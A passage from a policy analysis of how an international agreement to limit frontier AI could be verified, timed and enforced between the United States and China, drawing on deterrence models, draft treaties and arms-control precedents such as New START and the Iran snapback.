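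Adding false alarms to Gan's example shows one way this can happen. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a false alarm ends the pause and restarts the race, whether or not anyone is cheating. This reduces the gains from complying and from cheating by the same proportion, so deterring cheating still requires 0.0319 findings a month. But each country's gain from the deal falls from 1.5 to 1.2, and the most monitoring it will accept falls from 0.0556 findings a month to 0.0444. If the chance of a false alarm is above about 43%, neither country will sign.

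When cheating is rare, most alarms may be false. Suppose the other country has a 5% chance of cheating in a given year, and the monitoring system raises an alarm in 32% of years with cheating and 5% of honest years. Then only about a quarter of its alarms will be real. Requiring a second alarm from an independent system of the same quality would raise that share to about 68%, but only 10% of breaches would trigger both alarms, far too few to deter cheating.

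A better design would combine sensitive sensors with a much more reliable follow-up. If the sensors caught 40% of breaches and an inspection confirmed 80% of those, the system would again confirm 32% of all breaches. The follow-up would also have to leave time for a response.

Negotiators on a nuclear test ban faced a similar problem in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Seismic stations could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States and Britain wanted to inspect the sites of doubtful events. The Soviet Union regarded mandatory inspections as espionage. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground, where testing continued. An AI agreement could likewise leave out an activity that produces too many ambiguous signals, but companies might then shift their work to that activity.

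### Evidence that one side rejects

A government may have convincing evidence that it can't show to anyone else. If it learned of a secret training run from a spy or an intercepted message, it might lose the source by publishing the proof. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* cites research by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson showing that states hesitate to reveal violations for this reason. It would therefore be hard to produce the public findings in Gan's example from intelligence alone.

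Deterrence requires a government to expect that its rival will be convinced of a breach and will respond, even if the accused government admits nothing. But if other countries can't see the evidence, they may not support that response, and a government that wants to leave the agreement could invent a breach. An honest government that can't examine the evidence against it has no good way to refute the charge.

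The parties can prevent some disputes by agreeing in advance how to collect and interpret evidence. Both could test the same devices, keep sealed copies of the original records, and write down which readings count as a breach and which only justify an inspection. If American and Chinese inspectors visit a site together and disagree, they could publish both conclusions with their shared measurements.

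The agreement also needs a rule for refused access, since a host may have a legitimate secret to protect. The rule could let the host close a room if the host answers the inspectors' question another way within a fixed number of days, for example by proving that the room has too little power for a large cluster. A host that refused both the visit and the alternative would give stronger grounds for suspicion than Iraq did when it kept inspectors out of Saddam's palaces.

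## Setting deadlines, review dates and ways out

An agreement to limit frontier AI needs dates for at least four purposes: finishing the talks, carrying out obligations, answering a suspected breach, and ending or renewing the limit. These dates affect behaviour differently. For instance, a deadline for the talks can force a concession, while an expiry date can set off a race before the limit ends.

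### Deadlines for concluding the talks

A deadline speeds up talks only if both sides lose something when it passes. In the earlier example of holding out, each government's better deal was worth 300 to it in total and its worse one 100, while disagreeing forever left each 100 worse off. Suppose the chance of a deal disappears tonight, and the governments toss a coin to choose the deal if both offer to concede. A government gains by holding out only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to give in. If each has exactly a two-thirds chance of giving in, they reach a deal eight times out of nine. The other time, both refuse and lose a deal that each would have preferred to none. On average, each can expect about 167, compared with 100 when the dispute had no end date.

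Neither government has much reason to concede before the last day, because the other may still give in first. New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty, was due to expire in February 2021. The first Trump administration had wanted a verified freeze on all warheads in return for extending it by a year. Joe Biden took office with 16 days left, dropped the condition, and completed a five-year extension with Russia two days before the deadline. The change of president explains the concession better than the deadline does, but the deadline left no time to bargain for improvements.

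If the parties can easily get more time, refusing costs them only another month of disagreement and the contest of endurance resumes.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines set a deadline but no penalty for missing it. More than 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", and left the choice of limits to governments. About five weeks before the deadline, no government had publicly accepted a binding international limit on frontier AI. Campaigners can point to a missed deadline, but missing it does not in itself leave any government worse off.

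Failing to reach an agreement by a summit carries a mild penalty, since leaders dislike going home with nothing to announce. But they can avoid it with a vague statement, such as Trump's promise of "joint guardrails" after the Shenzhen meeting. Both presidents will face the same pressure at the G20 summit in December, and another vague statement can relieve it.

### Deadlines for obligations and inspections

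Once a treaty is in force, governments tend to leave the hardest work until last. The Chemical Weapons Convention tried to prevent this with intermediate targets. Countries had to destroy 1% of their most dangerous chemical weapons within three years, 20% within five, 45% within seven and all of them within ten, by April 2007. The United States needed more time and finished in July 2023, 11 years after its last extension ran out. The delay did little harm because inspectors could watch the remaining weapons.

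A late chip register would be more dangerous, because nobody could monitor the unregistered chips. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues gives countries 120 days to declare their chip clusters. In that time, at the speeds assumed earlier, 1,000 undeclared chips could complete four training runs at the draft's upper limit.

A start date also gives developers a strong reason to rush, for example by finishing their largest runs in May if they know a cap takes effect in June. The draft reduces the benefit of rushing by treating any later training of an existing model as post-training, which has a cap ten times lower.

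Scher and colleagues give a host country 24 hours to open a site suspected of a breach once the Executive Council, made up of the United States and China, has called for a challenge inspection. During that time, officials can watch the site and check people and vehicles leaving it. But the council acts by consensus, so either government can block an inspection on its own territory. The inspection article also sets no time limit for the council's decision, which is the step most likely to cause delay and must come before the 24 hours begin.

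### How an agreement can weaken while both sides comply

A deadline for answering a breach can become too long as an agreement ages, even if nobody has cheated. In the pause Gan models, both countries stop making AI more capable but keep installing chips. Their computing power doubles every six months, but their capacity for research doubles only once a year because extra chips bring diminishing returns. A follower that starts cheating in the second year therefore covers the same distance faster than one that starts on the first day.

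| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Findings needed a month to deter it | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Suppose the agreement requires inspectors to find any secret programme within a year of its start. If a follower starts cheating on the agreement's first day, that is just soon enough to catch it before it passes the leader. If the follower starts 12 months into the agreement and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower passed the leader more than a month before they found out.

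The parties can tighten the standard, but this raises monitoring costs. By month 24, a pause gives each country only 0.70 after those costs, compared with 1.0 from a race, so both would rather race. The monitoring needed for deterrence reaches the most they will pay for 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months. After that, the countries can no longer sustain cooperation, even though the follower is exactly as far behind as it was at the start.

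The next table shows how changes to one assumption at a time move that date.

| Change | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting development takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
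| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

A month's delay in restarting research shortens the agreement by about four months. Governments could reduce that delay before any breach, for example by keeping research teams together on safety work.

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer. In Gan's simulation, it cuts the risk of a 36-month joint pause by 32%. He applies the same cut to the 10% risk in his bargaining example, which lowers it to 6.8% and raises the payoff from pausing from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country is then less tempted to break the agreement and will pay more for monitoring. A catch-up time of 5.44 months is enough, instead of 6.89. Inspectors would have to check the safety research too, but the agreement would still last longer as long as this raises the unit cost of monitoring by less than 27%.

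The planned pause lasts 36 months. From month 31.8, the follower would need more time to catch up than the pause has left, so the leader would restart on schedule before a secret programme could pass it. The figure of 31.8 months therefore marks the point where the calculation stops applying rather than a failure.

A series of very short pauses, each ending before a cheating rival could catch up, protects the leader only if renewal requires fresh evidence that the other side has complied. Otherwise, a leader that doesn't know about the cheating will renew the pause.

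### When the rivals are closer together

The follower in the main example gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. These help it less as it closes the gap, so its progress slows. A follower that relies more on its own research doesn't slow down like this, and it also benefits more from new chips. If the leader's discoveries provide only 41% of its initial progress, at the start of the pause it would need 7.6 months to catch up, and cooperation is supportable for just 2.5 months. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, no agreement can start at the original monitoring cost.

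Halving that cost would let the two countries start an agreement, but by Gan's formula it would be supportable for only about five months.

If the two countries are equally capable, a secret advance immediately puts the cheat ahead. How long cooperation can be sustained then depends on how large a lead the cheat needs to win. Cooperation can be sustained for 12.4 months if the decisive lead equals a year of full-speed progress, but not at all if six months of progress is enough.

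The date also depends on the share of control the leader expects to get in a race. If the leader expected 55% instead of 50%, the follower would gain less from pausing, and the date would move earlier, to month 10.8. If the leader expected only 45%, the date would move later, to month 25.7.

China may be closer to the United States than the main example assumes. In that example, the follower does as much independent research as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would support. That seems low for a country whose companies release models not far behind the American ones. By the same formula, a follower with a quarter of the leader's computing power and no help from the leader's discoveries would initially need about eight months to catch up, and cooperation would be supportable for about three months.

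### What the dates depend on

The result that the response window shrinks depends only on the follower's research capacity continuing to grow while both countries stand still, but the dates depend on many other assumptions.

Gan assumes that a follower wins as soon as it passes the paused leader. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and still reaches AI that surpasses human scientists first, in month 39.6. If the winner is whoever reaches that level first, the follower's breakout fails. Gan also holds the leader's opportunity to cheat constant, with a 12-month response window. If that window shrinks as computing power grows, the date may move from month 18.9 to 12.4.

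How long cooperation can last also depends on how dangerous a race would be. The bargaining example uses a 40% risk for a race, but the simulation gives 80%. At 80%, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to cheating, so its threat to restart doesn't deter cheating. After six months of safety research, a race is survivable enough to make the threat credible, but cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. At a risk of 28%, a pause is worth so little that cooperation lasts about three days unless monitoring becomes cheaper.

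The model leaves out repeated renewals, which could make cooperation easier because each government would have future benefits to lose. It also takes the growth of computing power as given, although an agreement could limit that growth. If neither country could add chips, the follower's catch-up time would stop shrinking, so a limit on chip production may do more to sustain a long pause than a stricter inspection timetable.

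### When a term runs out

New START shows that a known expiry date does not guarantee a successor. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia used in 2021, so both knew it would end on 5 February 2026. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and inspections, which had stopped during the pandemic, never resumed. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump called it a good idea, but the two governments signed nothing before the treaty ended.

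New START's expiry ended the legal caps on the United States and Russia, along with their rights to inspections and data exchanges, without either side having to break the treaty or give notice. Trump said he wanted a new and better treaty instead of an extension. A few days later, Russia's foreign minister said Moscow would stay within the old caps as long as Washington did. That left only tacit restraint, which is hard to check without inspections because satellites can't show how many warheads a missile carries. If an AI agreement lapsed in the same way, each side would be left guessing about the work inside the other's data centres.

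States also prepare for expiry while the limits still apply. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 ran until at least the end of 1936 and required two years' notice to end it. When Japan gave notice in December 1934, its navy was already designing battleships far larger than the treaty allowed, which the treaty did not prohibit. It laid down the first, the *Yamato*, in November 1937. An AI developer could likewise spend the last year of a pause building data centres, preparing data and writing training code.

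A long pause makes the race that follows it faster. In Gan's simulation, the leader takes 18 months to reach AI that surpasses human scientists, but only 3.6 months after a 36-month pause, because it has so many more chips by then. Safety researchers would gain three years, but governments would have far less time to react if something went wrong. Raising the limit in small steps would avoid a sudden restart.

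An expiry date can also give weaker parties some bargaining power. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years. When a 1995 conference extended it indefinitely, states without nuclear weapons obtained promises in return, including a commitment to complete a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996. Once the treaty was permanent, they could no longer threaten to withhold an extension. A state that is behind in AI might want a fixed term for the same reason.

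### Choosing what should end the limit

Governments could tie the end of a limit to safety instead of a date. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines a cap on training compute that the parties raise in stages, and calls each condition for raising it a relaxation condition. Finke looked for precedents in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None of these treaties names an achievement that would end it. Mostly they set out how a state may leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

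Finke rates possible conditions on four qualities: accuracy, sovereignty, how easily the parties can verify the condition, and whether earlier treaties have used something similar. He considers accuracy the most important, followed by sovereignty. Accuracy means that the condition reflects the real danger, even when companies are trying to satisfy it on paper. Sovereignty means that a government can still leave if its own judgement changes.

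| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the limit has no planned end) | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

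Everyone can easily check when a fixed term ends, but the end date does not depend on how safe AI has become. Companies also know exactly when to lobby against renewal.

A scheduled review lets the parties consider new evidence, but its effect depends on what happens if they disagree. If the default is for the limit to lapse, one government can end it by refusing to agree, and if the default is for it to continue, one government can keep it in force after the danger has passed. Negotiators may find this default harder to settle than the review date, since the country that expects to win a race will prefer a lapse.

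Governments could instead ask a council of experts whether the overall risk of catastrophe is acceptable, but the experts would then have to weigh mass unemployment against the danger of losing control of AI, which governments will want to do themselves. Finke therefore considers narrower questions, such as whether researchers have solved a published list of technical problems. These questions leave less room for political judgement, but the parties would first have to agree that solving those problems was enough.

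Proof of safety would be the most reassuring condition, but it is the furthest from being available. Finke describes research that aims to extract the algorithms from a trained model and prove mathematically that they obey stated rules, though he notes that many developers consider provably safe AI out of reach. Another approach tries to list all the concepts a model uses to produce its answers, but researchers have no agreed way to tell when the list is complete.

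A third approach is to pay people to attack a system's safeguards. In one test that Finke reports, testers spent 3,000 hours in total, and no single tester got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed the limit too early.

The absence of incidents is easier to measure, but Finke's "medium" rating for its accuracy seems generous. He says that a period without incidents under the limits would not show that AI would be safe without them. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also deliberately cause an incident. One database counted 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors, so a strict version of this condition might never be met.

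Finke recommends a combination in which the limit would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out detailed conditions for relaxing it. These would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and would need the parties' approval. If the parties couldn't agree, they could extend the limit by two years or let the agreement end. He took the idea from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states to research before they knew what restrictions they needed. In his version, the restrictions start immediately because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer.

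This would mean negotiators don't have to define safe AI before they sign, but it would also give a reluctant government an easy way out. That government could take part for five years, reject whatever the organisation proposes, refuse the extension and start racing with a much larger stock of chips. The agreement could prevent this by continuing the existing limit for a further period whenever the parties reject the new conditions.

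Five years is also a long time to leave a compute threshold unchanged. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a training run at the threshold could achieve by the end what would have taken 243 times as much compute at the start. This would in effect relax the cap, even if none of the conditions for relaxing it had been met.

### Withdrawal and notice

A government may need to leave the agreement because of something its members can't control, such as an outside country approaching the frontier. Finke would allow withdrawal only in extraordinary circumstances and with four months' notice. If no outside country could reach the frontier, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

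He bases the notice period on how long it takes to build a data centre. In his scenario, a country outside the agreement has obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took around four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt site would take 12 months. With a four-month notice period, a member that gives notice when construction begins would be free to resume its own development just as the outsider finishes building. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of the 86 international agreements he cites.

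The calculation works only if members notice the construction immediately. If they discover it two months late, the outsider could start training two months before they are released from the agreement. An outsider that rents or converts an existing building would be ready sooner, but it would still have to carry out the training run, which gives members some extra time. The period would also have to change with construction times, so it might be better for the agreement to set out how to calculate it than to fix a number of months.

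A notice period also has to protect the remaining members from the one that leaves. Four months seems adequate if the departing country stays paused until the period ends, because the others can prepare to restart at the same time. It protects them less if the country secretly prepared for a year before giving notice, so inspectors would need full access until the last day. Longer notice would make an opportunistic exit less attractive but would also keep members bound for longer while an outsider catches up.

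Omitting an exit clause makes lawful withdrawal harder, but it may not stop a state from leaving. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally can't withdraw from a treaty without such a clause unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state may also cite a fundamental change of circumstances, but only one the parties didn't foresee. If negotiators discussed the possibility of an outside country catching up, a state would find it hard to call that unforeseen. A government that believes its survival is at stake may leave anyway, without the warning that a lawful withdrawal would give the others.

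Vague exit terms cause disputes too. In 1993, North Korea suspended its first withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003, it claimed that only that one day of notice remained and that it would be out of the treaty the next day. Many other members still don't recognise the withdrawal. An AI agreement should specify whether a suspended notice period restarts in full.

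Under the Paris climate agreement, no member could give notice of withdrawal for the first three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it couldn't do so until November 2020, and Biden brought it back a few months later. A similar waiting period could protect an AI limit from a single change of government. The delay would be dangerous in an emergency, so the agreement would need an exception for a confirmed breach or a country outside the agreement nearing the frontier.

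### The timing of the MIRI draft and Plan A

Scher and colleagues want their halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think may take decades. They suggest these conditions for lifting it: a years-long record of solving alignment problems, expert consensus that the methods would work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and the spread of dangerous AI, and a cautious global project under international monitoring. Leaders could add others, such as measures against unemployment or the concentration of power.

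By Finke's standards, these conditions are accurate but hard to verify. The draft doesn't say how many years of success are enough or which experts must agree. Since the United States and China each have a veto over changes, either could keep the halt in place by disputing the evidence. Scher and colleagues would probably accept that, because they consider ending a halt too early far worse than ending it too late. But a government that expects a veto to block it for decades has a stronger reason to cheat or leave.

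The shrinking response window is also a problem for the draft, because it allows companies to keep producing chips. It bans research on better chips, which should slow the growth of computing power but wouldn't stop it. Scher and colleagues considered a stricter version that would dismantle existing chips and the industry that makes them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the capacity for a breakout. They rejected it because they think governments can track chips well enough, and because they wanted to preserve the benefits of today's AI. That may be a reasonable choice for a two-year halt, but continued chip production looks like a much larger risk over two decades.

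Plan A has firmer dates. The United States and China make their deal in 2029, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. The AI Futures Project says that without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* contrasts the plan with a complete and permanent pause, which Plan A's designers call Plan S. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers" and that avoiding the risks is necessary to enjoy the benefits.

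The five-year pause is the weakest part of that timetable. If computing power kept doubling every six months, then by the end of such a pause the follower in Gan's main example could catch up in about one month. That figure doesn't apply directly to Plan A, because Plan A starts its pause with more capable AI and puts the chip supply under joint control. But it suggests that the two governments would have to stop or greatly slow the installation of new chips after 2035, or be able to detect and respond to a breach within weeks.

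The agreement also has to survive for 11 years. Friedman reports that the plan's designers see about a 48% chance that it would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten. If that risk were the same every year, the chance of collapse or serious impairment would be about one in three before the pause began in 2035, and slightly more than even before the restart in 2040. Each country would have to plan from the first day for an early end.

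A participant in the online discussion of the plan thinks its designers already expect the deal to fall apart eventually, so they slow AI only enough for alignment research to get ahead. It would then make sense to do the most valuable safety research early in the agreement, before the pause, even if more capable AI could do the same work faster later. The restart date also needs a rule, because if alignment remains unsolved in 2040, the governments will have to decide whether to wait. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for lacking decision procedures, and that criticism applies most strongly to this decision.

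## Answering a suspected or proven breach

In 1961 the strategist Fred Iklé complained that governments had put great effort into detecting violations of arms control agreements and very little into deciding how to respond. His *Foreign Affairs* article *After Detection – What?* argued that a government tempted to cheat worries less about being caught than about what it would lose afterwards, and it may expect to lose little. The other side's evidence will probably be incomplete, rearming is expensive, and leaders who signed a treaty don't like to admit that it has failed. In March 1935, Germany openly announced an air force and conscription, both of which the Treaty of Versailles forbade. Three months later, Britain signed an agreement that allowed Germany a navy 35% as large as its own.

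Governments might have weeks rather than years to decide how to respond to a breach of an AI limit, so they would need to work out most of their response in advance.

### From suspicion to a finding

Suppose one government notices that a warehouse in the other country is drawing about seven megawatts, enough to power 10,000 undeclared H100-equivalents. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues describes what can happen next.

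| Step | Who decides | Time allowed | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Any member | No limit | Nobody |
| Explanation | The accused government | 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint, five days to explain | Nobody, though the answer may be empty |
| Inspection | The Executive Council | No limit for the decision, then 24 hours to open the site | The United States or China |
| Finding and penalties | The Executive Council | No limit | The United States or China |
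| "Protective Actions", up to military force | Any member with credible evidence | No limit | Nobody beforehand |

Scher and colleagues allow five days for an explanation, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, and they say that five may still be too long. At the speeds assumed earlier, 10,000 chips can finish a training run at the draft's upper limit in about three days, so the run could be over before the explanation arrives. A site with 22,500 chips would need 31 hours and could finish before the accused government had to acknowledge the complaint.

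If the accused government replies that the warehouse is mining cryptocurrency, the other government can ask for an inspection. Any accused government can reject individual inspectors, but only the United States and China, the two members most able to build superintelligence, can veto an inspection of their own sites. Each can also veto a council finding against it and the resulting penalties, which include extra monitoring, the surrender of chips and a call for sanctions.

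The Chemical Weapons Convention has the opposite default, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. An AI agreement could copy this by letting an inspection proceed unless a panel of other members stopped it. However, no member of the convention is known to have requested a challenge inspection since it took effect in 1997, perhaps because a public accusation can damage relations and an inspection that finds nothing is embarrassing.

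Private clarification has worked better for honest misunderstandings. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union complained in a joint commission that covers over American missile silos could hide violations. The United States said the covers protected construction work from the weather, but later made them smaller.

The last step in the draft, which no member can veto, lets a single member act on its own evidence without a finding by the council. It must first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, unless there is no time. If the United States and China accuse each other and either finds the other's explanation unsatisfactory, it can therefore decide alone how to respond. The council reviews the action afterwards, but it again needs consensus, so either government can block a ruling against itself.

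### The threat to resume development

The simplest answer to a breach is to end one's own pause. Gan tests whether a government with proof of cheating would really do this. Restarting pays only if

(1 − p₂) × χ × Z > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁) × Y

In this formula, p₂ is the risk of catastrophe if both countries race, and p₁ is the risk if only the cheat advances. Z is the value of strategic control, χ is the share of that value the government expects from a race, and Y is the value of survival. The cost of development is c, and the cost of pausing is d.

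1. The strategic value recovered by restarting is 0.6 × ½ × 4, or 1.2.
2. Development costs 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6, more than continuing to pause.
3. The added risk to survival costs (0.4 − 0.2) × 1, or 0.2.
4. Restarting recovers 1.2 and costs 0.8, so the threat is credible.

The next table applies the same formula to other inputs.

| Change | Value recovered | Added cost and risk | Credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
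| None | 1.2 | 0.8 | Yes |
| A race carries a 60% risk | 0.8 | 1.0 | No |
| The same, and the cheat's advance alone carries 45% | 0.8 | 0.75 | Yes |
| A race carries 60%, but restarting costs only 0.3 more than pausing | 0.8 | 0.7 | Yes |
| A race carries an 80% risk | 0.4 | 1.2 | No |
| Survival is worth 4 instead of 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | No |

A government's threat to restart a race if a rival cheats is less credible when the race is more dangerous. The government is less likely to survive to enjoy the control it recovers, and it takes a larger risk with everything else it values. A rival that knows how much the government fears a race therefore has less reason to fear a restart. Governments that place a high value on survival have the same difficulty making the threat credible. Their threat becomes more credible if they fear the cheat's own project, because then waiting is dangerous too.

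In Gan's simulation, at 80% risk, the threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and no amount of monitoring deters a breach before then. An agreement between governments that believe the risk is this high would need some other protection, such as keeping the largest clusters switched off under inspection for the first six months.

The formula compares waiting only with a full race, but a leader could restart more slowly. In another of Gan's simulations, the follower races while the leader puts 5% of its computing power into making AI more capable and 25% into safety. The global risk is 41%, compared with 80% when both race at full speed. With 41% as the race risk in the formula, the leader recovers 1.18 by restarting and loses 0.81, so the threat is credible again if the leader still expects half of the control.

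A leader that restarts slowly must still move fast enough to keep its lead. In the main example, this takes only about 0.86% of the leader's computing power, because the follower does little research of its own. By the same formula, the share is about 9% if the follower's own research runs at 42% of the leader's pace, and 50%, which is full speed, if the two are equal. The timing of the slowdown also matters. A rule that slows the leader whenever its own monthly risk gets too high raises the global risk to 97%, because most of the delay comes late, when both countries have very capable systems.

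Governments can also make the threat more credible by keeping research teams and equipment ready, which makes it easier to restart. But the other side may see this as preparation for a breakout.

### Comparing the responses

| Response | Speed | Cost to the government using it | Reversibility | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming development | Weeks or months, depending on preparation | Development costs and a greater risk of catastrophe | Low, because new knowledge remains | High, since other members will probably follow |
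| Suspending benefits | Days | Lost sales and cooperation | High for future deliveries | Low |
| Sanctions | Days to announce, months or years to take effect | High between large trading partners | Fairly high | Medium |
| Snapback | 30 days under the Iran deal | Similar to sanctions | Low if lifting them again needs a new vote | Medium |
| Shutting off chips | Minutes, if the switch works | Low, unless the other side does the same | High if the chips survive | High if the economy depends on them |
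| Force | Hours to weeks | Retaliation, possibly war | None for what it destroys | Very high |

Suspending benefits suits a breach that there is plenty of time to correct. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, at a site that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow. The United States stayed in the treaty but later said it would sign no new agreement on strategic arms until the Soviet Union corrected the violation. The Soviet Union admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar, and the two countries signed START in 1991. The six-year wait for that admission was tolerable because one radar could not decide the Cold War in that time, but a hidden training cluster might decide an AI race sooner.

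Sanctions between the United States and China would hurt both countries. In April 2025 the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%, and China raised tariffs on American goods to 125%. About a month later they agreed to cut most of the increases. A government considering a breach could reasonably expect similar penalties to be short-lived.

An agreement could match the response to the severity of the breach. A country that submitted its chip register late might lose its next delivery of chips. If it refused to open a large undeclared site, the other side might be allowed to resume development after a fixed number of days. If these responses were written down, a government would not have to choose between ignoring a small violation and ending the agreement over it.

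### The Iran deal's snapback

A snapback clause restores earlier penalties without a new agreement. Under the one in the 2015 Iran deal, a participant could notify the UN Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to meet its obligations. The old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them off. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so the veto, which members can usually use to block sanctions, could instead restore them. Russia or China therefore could not protect Iran with a veto.

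The United States tried to use the clause in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members objected that the United States was no longer a participant, and the Council took no action.

Britain, France and Germany used the clause on 28 August 2025. They offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran resumed talks with the United States, let inspectors return to its nuclear sites and accounted for its highly enriched uranium. They were not satisfied with Iran's response. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions off got four of 15 votes. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time, and the European Union restored its own sanctions two days later.

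The procedure worked as its drafters intended, but it was used late. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019, and by August 2025 Israel and the United States had already bombed its nuclear sites. The three European governments also faced a deadline, because the clause was due to expire on 18 October 2025. They had kept it as a threat for years because they could use it only once.

The restored sanctions also had limited support. Russia and China called their restoration legally void and said they did not recognise them. Iran declared that its understanding on inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency, reached earlier in September, no longer applied. American sanctions had been restricting Iran's oil trade since 2018, so the UN measures added less pressure than they would have in 2015. The case shows that a clause can stop a veto from blocking sanctions, but it gives no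 evidence that a clause can make a powerful country enforce them.

In a US–China agreement, a similar clause would let either government restore penalties on its own. That would protect a victim of cheating, but it would also make it easy for a government to leave the agreement if it wanted to. The agreement would have to state who may use the clause, what evidence they must present, and whether they can still use it after breaking the agreement themselves. The clause should also last as long as the limit. Snapback can only restore restrictions on what a government can still withhold. If the United States had relaxed its chip controls as part of the deal, snapback would stop future sales but would not affect the chips already running in China.

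### Shutting off chips

A shut-off switch would work on chips a country already has. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), by Onni Aarne and James Petrie, describes chips with a secure processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor checks the chip's work against agreed rules as the chip runs. It could report violations to the other side or block them, and governments could change the rules with signed updates.

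The argument for such hardware is that it leaves a cheat with only a short lead. In the earlier example, inspections every six months and a restart time of two months could give a secret project an eight-month lead. An immediate alarm would reduce that to the two months needed to restart. Gan's main follower would need more than two months to catch up even two years into a pause, so the leader would have time to respond. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need 4.4 months at the start of the pause, 2.37 after one year and 1.22 after two. After two years, even an immediate alarm would therefore come too late to stop this follower from catching up, unless the leader could restart faster.

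This works only for chips that have the device. A country could train on older or hidden chips, or get past the enclosure without triggering an alarm. It could also prepare its code and data before breaking the rules, so its real lead might be longer than the time since the alarm. Defenders can reply that an enclosure may disable the chip when someone opens it, and that other monitoring can cover the older chips. It is still unknown whether an enclosure could survive attack by a state's best engineers.

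The MIRI draft provides two ways to shut chips down. Chips may contain a remote switch that the Executive Council can use if it can't verify compliance. Owners must also power chips down whenever the technical body decides that its methods can't give enough assurance about how the chips are used. The second rule is useful because it doesn't require proof of a breach. But the council can use the remote switch only by consensus, and each of its members can veto the technical body's decisions, so neither rule binds the United States or China against its will.

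Expiring permits could solve this. If every large cluster needed a new signature from both governments each month, either government could shut one down by refusing to sign, and the accused could not keep its chips running by withholding consent. As with snapback, each side could also hurt an honest partner, for example by refusing to sign in order to win an unrelated trade dispute. The agreement could reduce this danger by blocking only training during a disagreement and letting chips continue to serve existing customers.

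Under Plan A, as described in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country could hold a kill switch for the data centres that the other builds after the deal. The countries could also build data centres within the rival's reach, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Either country could then destroy the other's data centres without attacking its homeland, which Kokotajlo hopes would avoid a world war.

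This arrangement doesn't depend on a council, and it should discourage a first strike as long as the switches are secure. If the United States destroyed China's new data centres, China would still hold the switch for the American ones. But a country that secretly disabled its rival's switch could destroy the rival's computing power and keep its own. Each side would therefore need a way to test its switch regularly without setting it off.

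Using the switches also does more damage as time passes. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037, and AI does most of the work. Destroying the new data centres would by then destroy much of the economy. A president might hesitate to do that over a suspected training run, and a rival could exploit that. The threat is more believable in the early years, or if each switch controls a small group of data centres so that a government can shut down some without losing them all.

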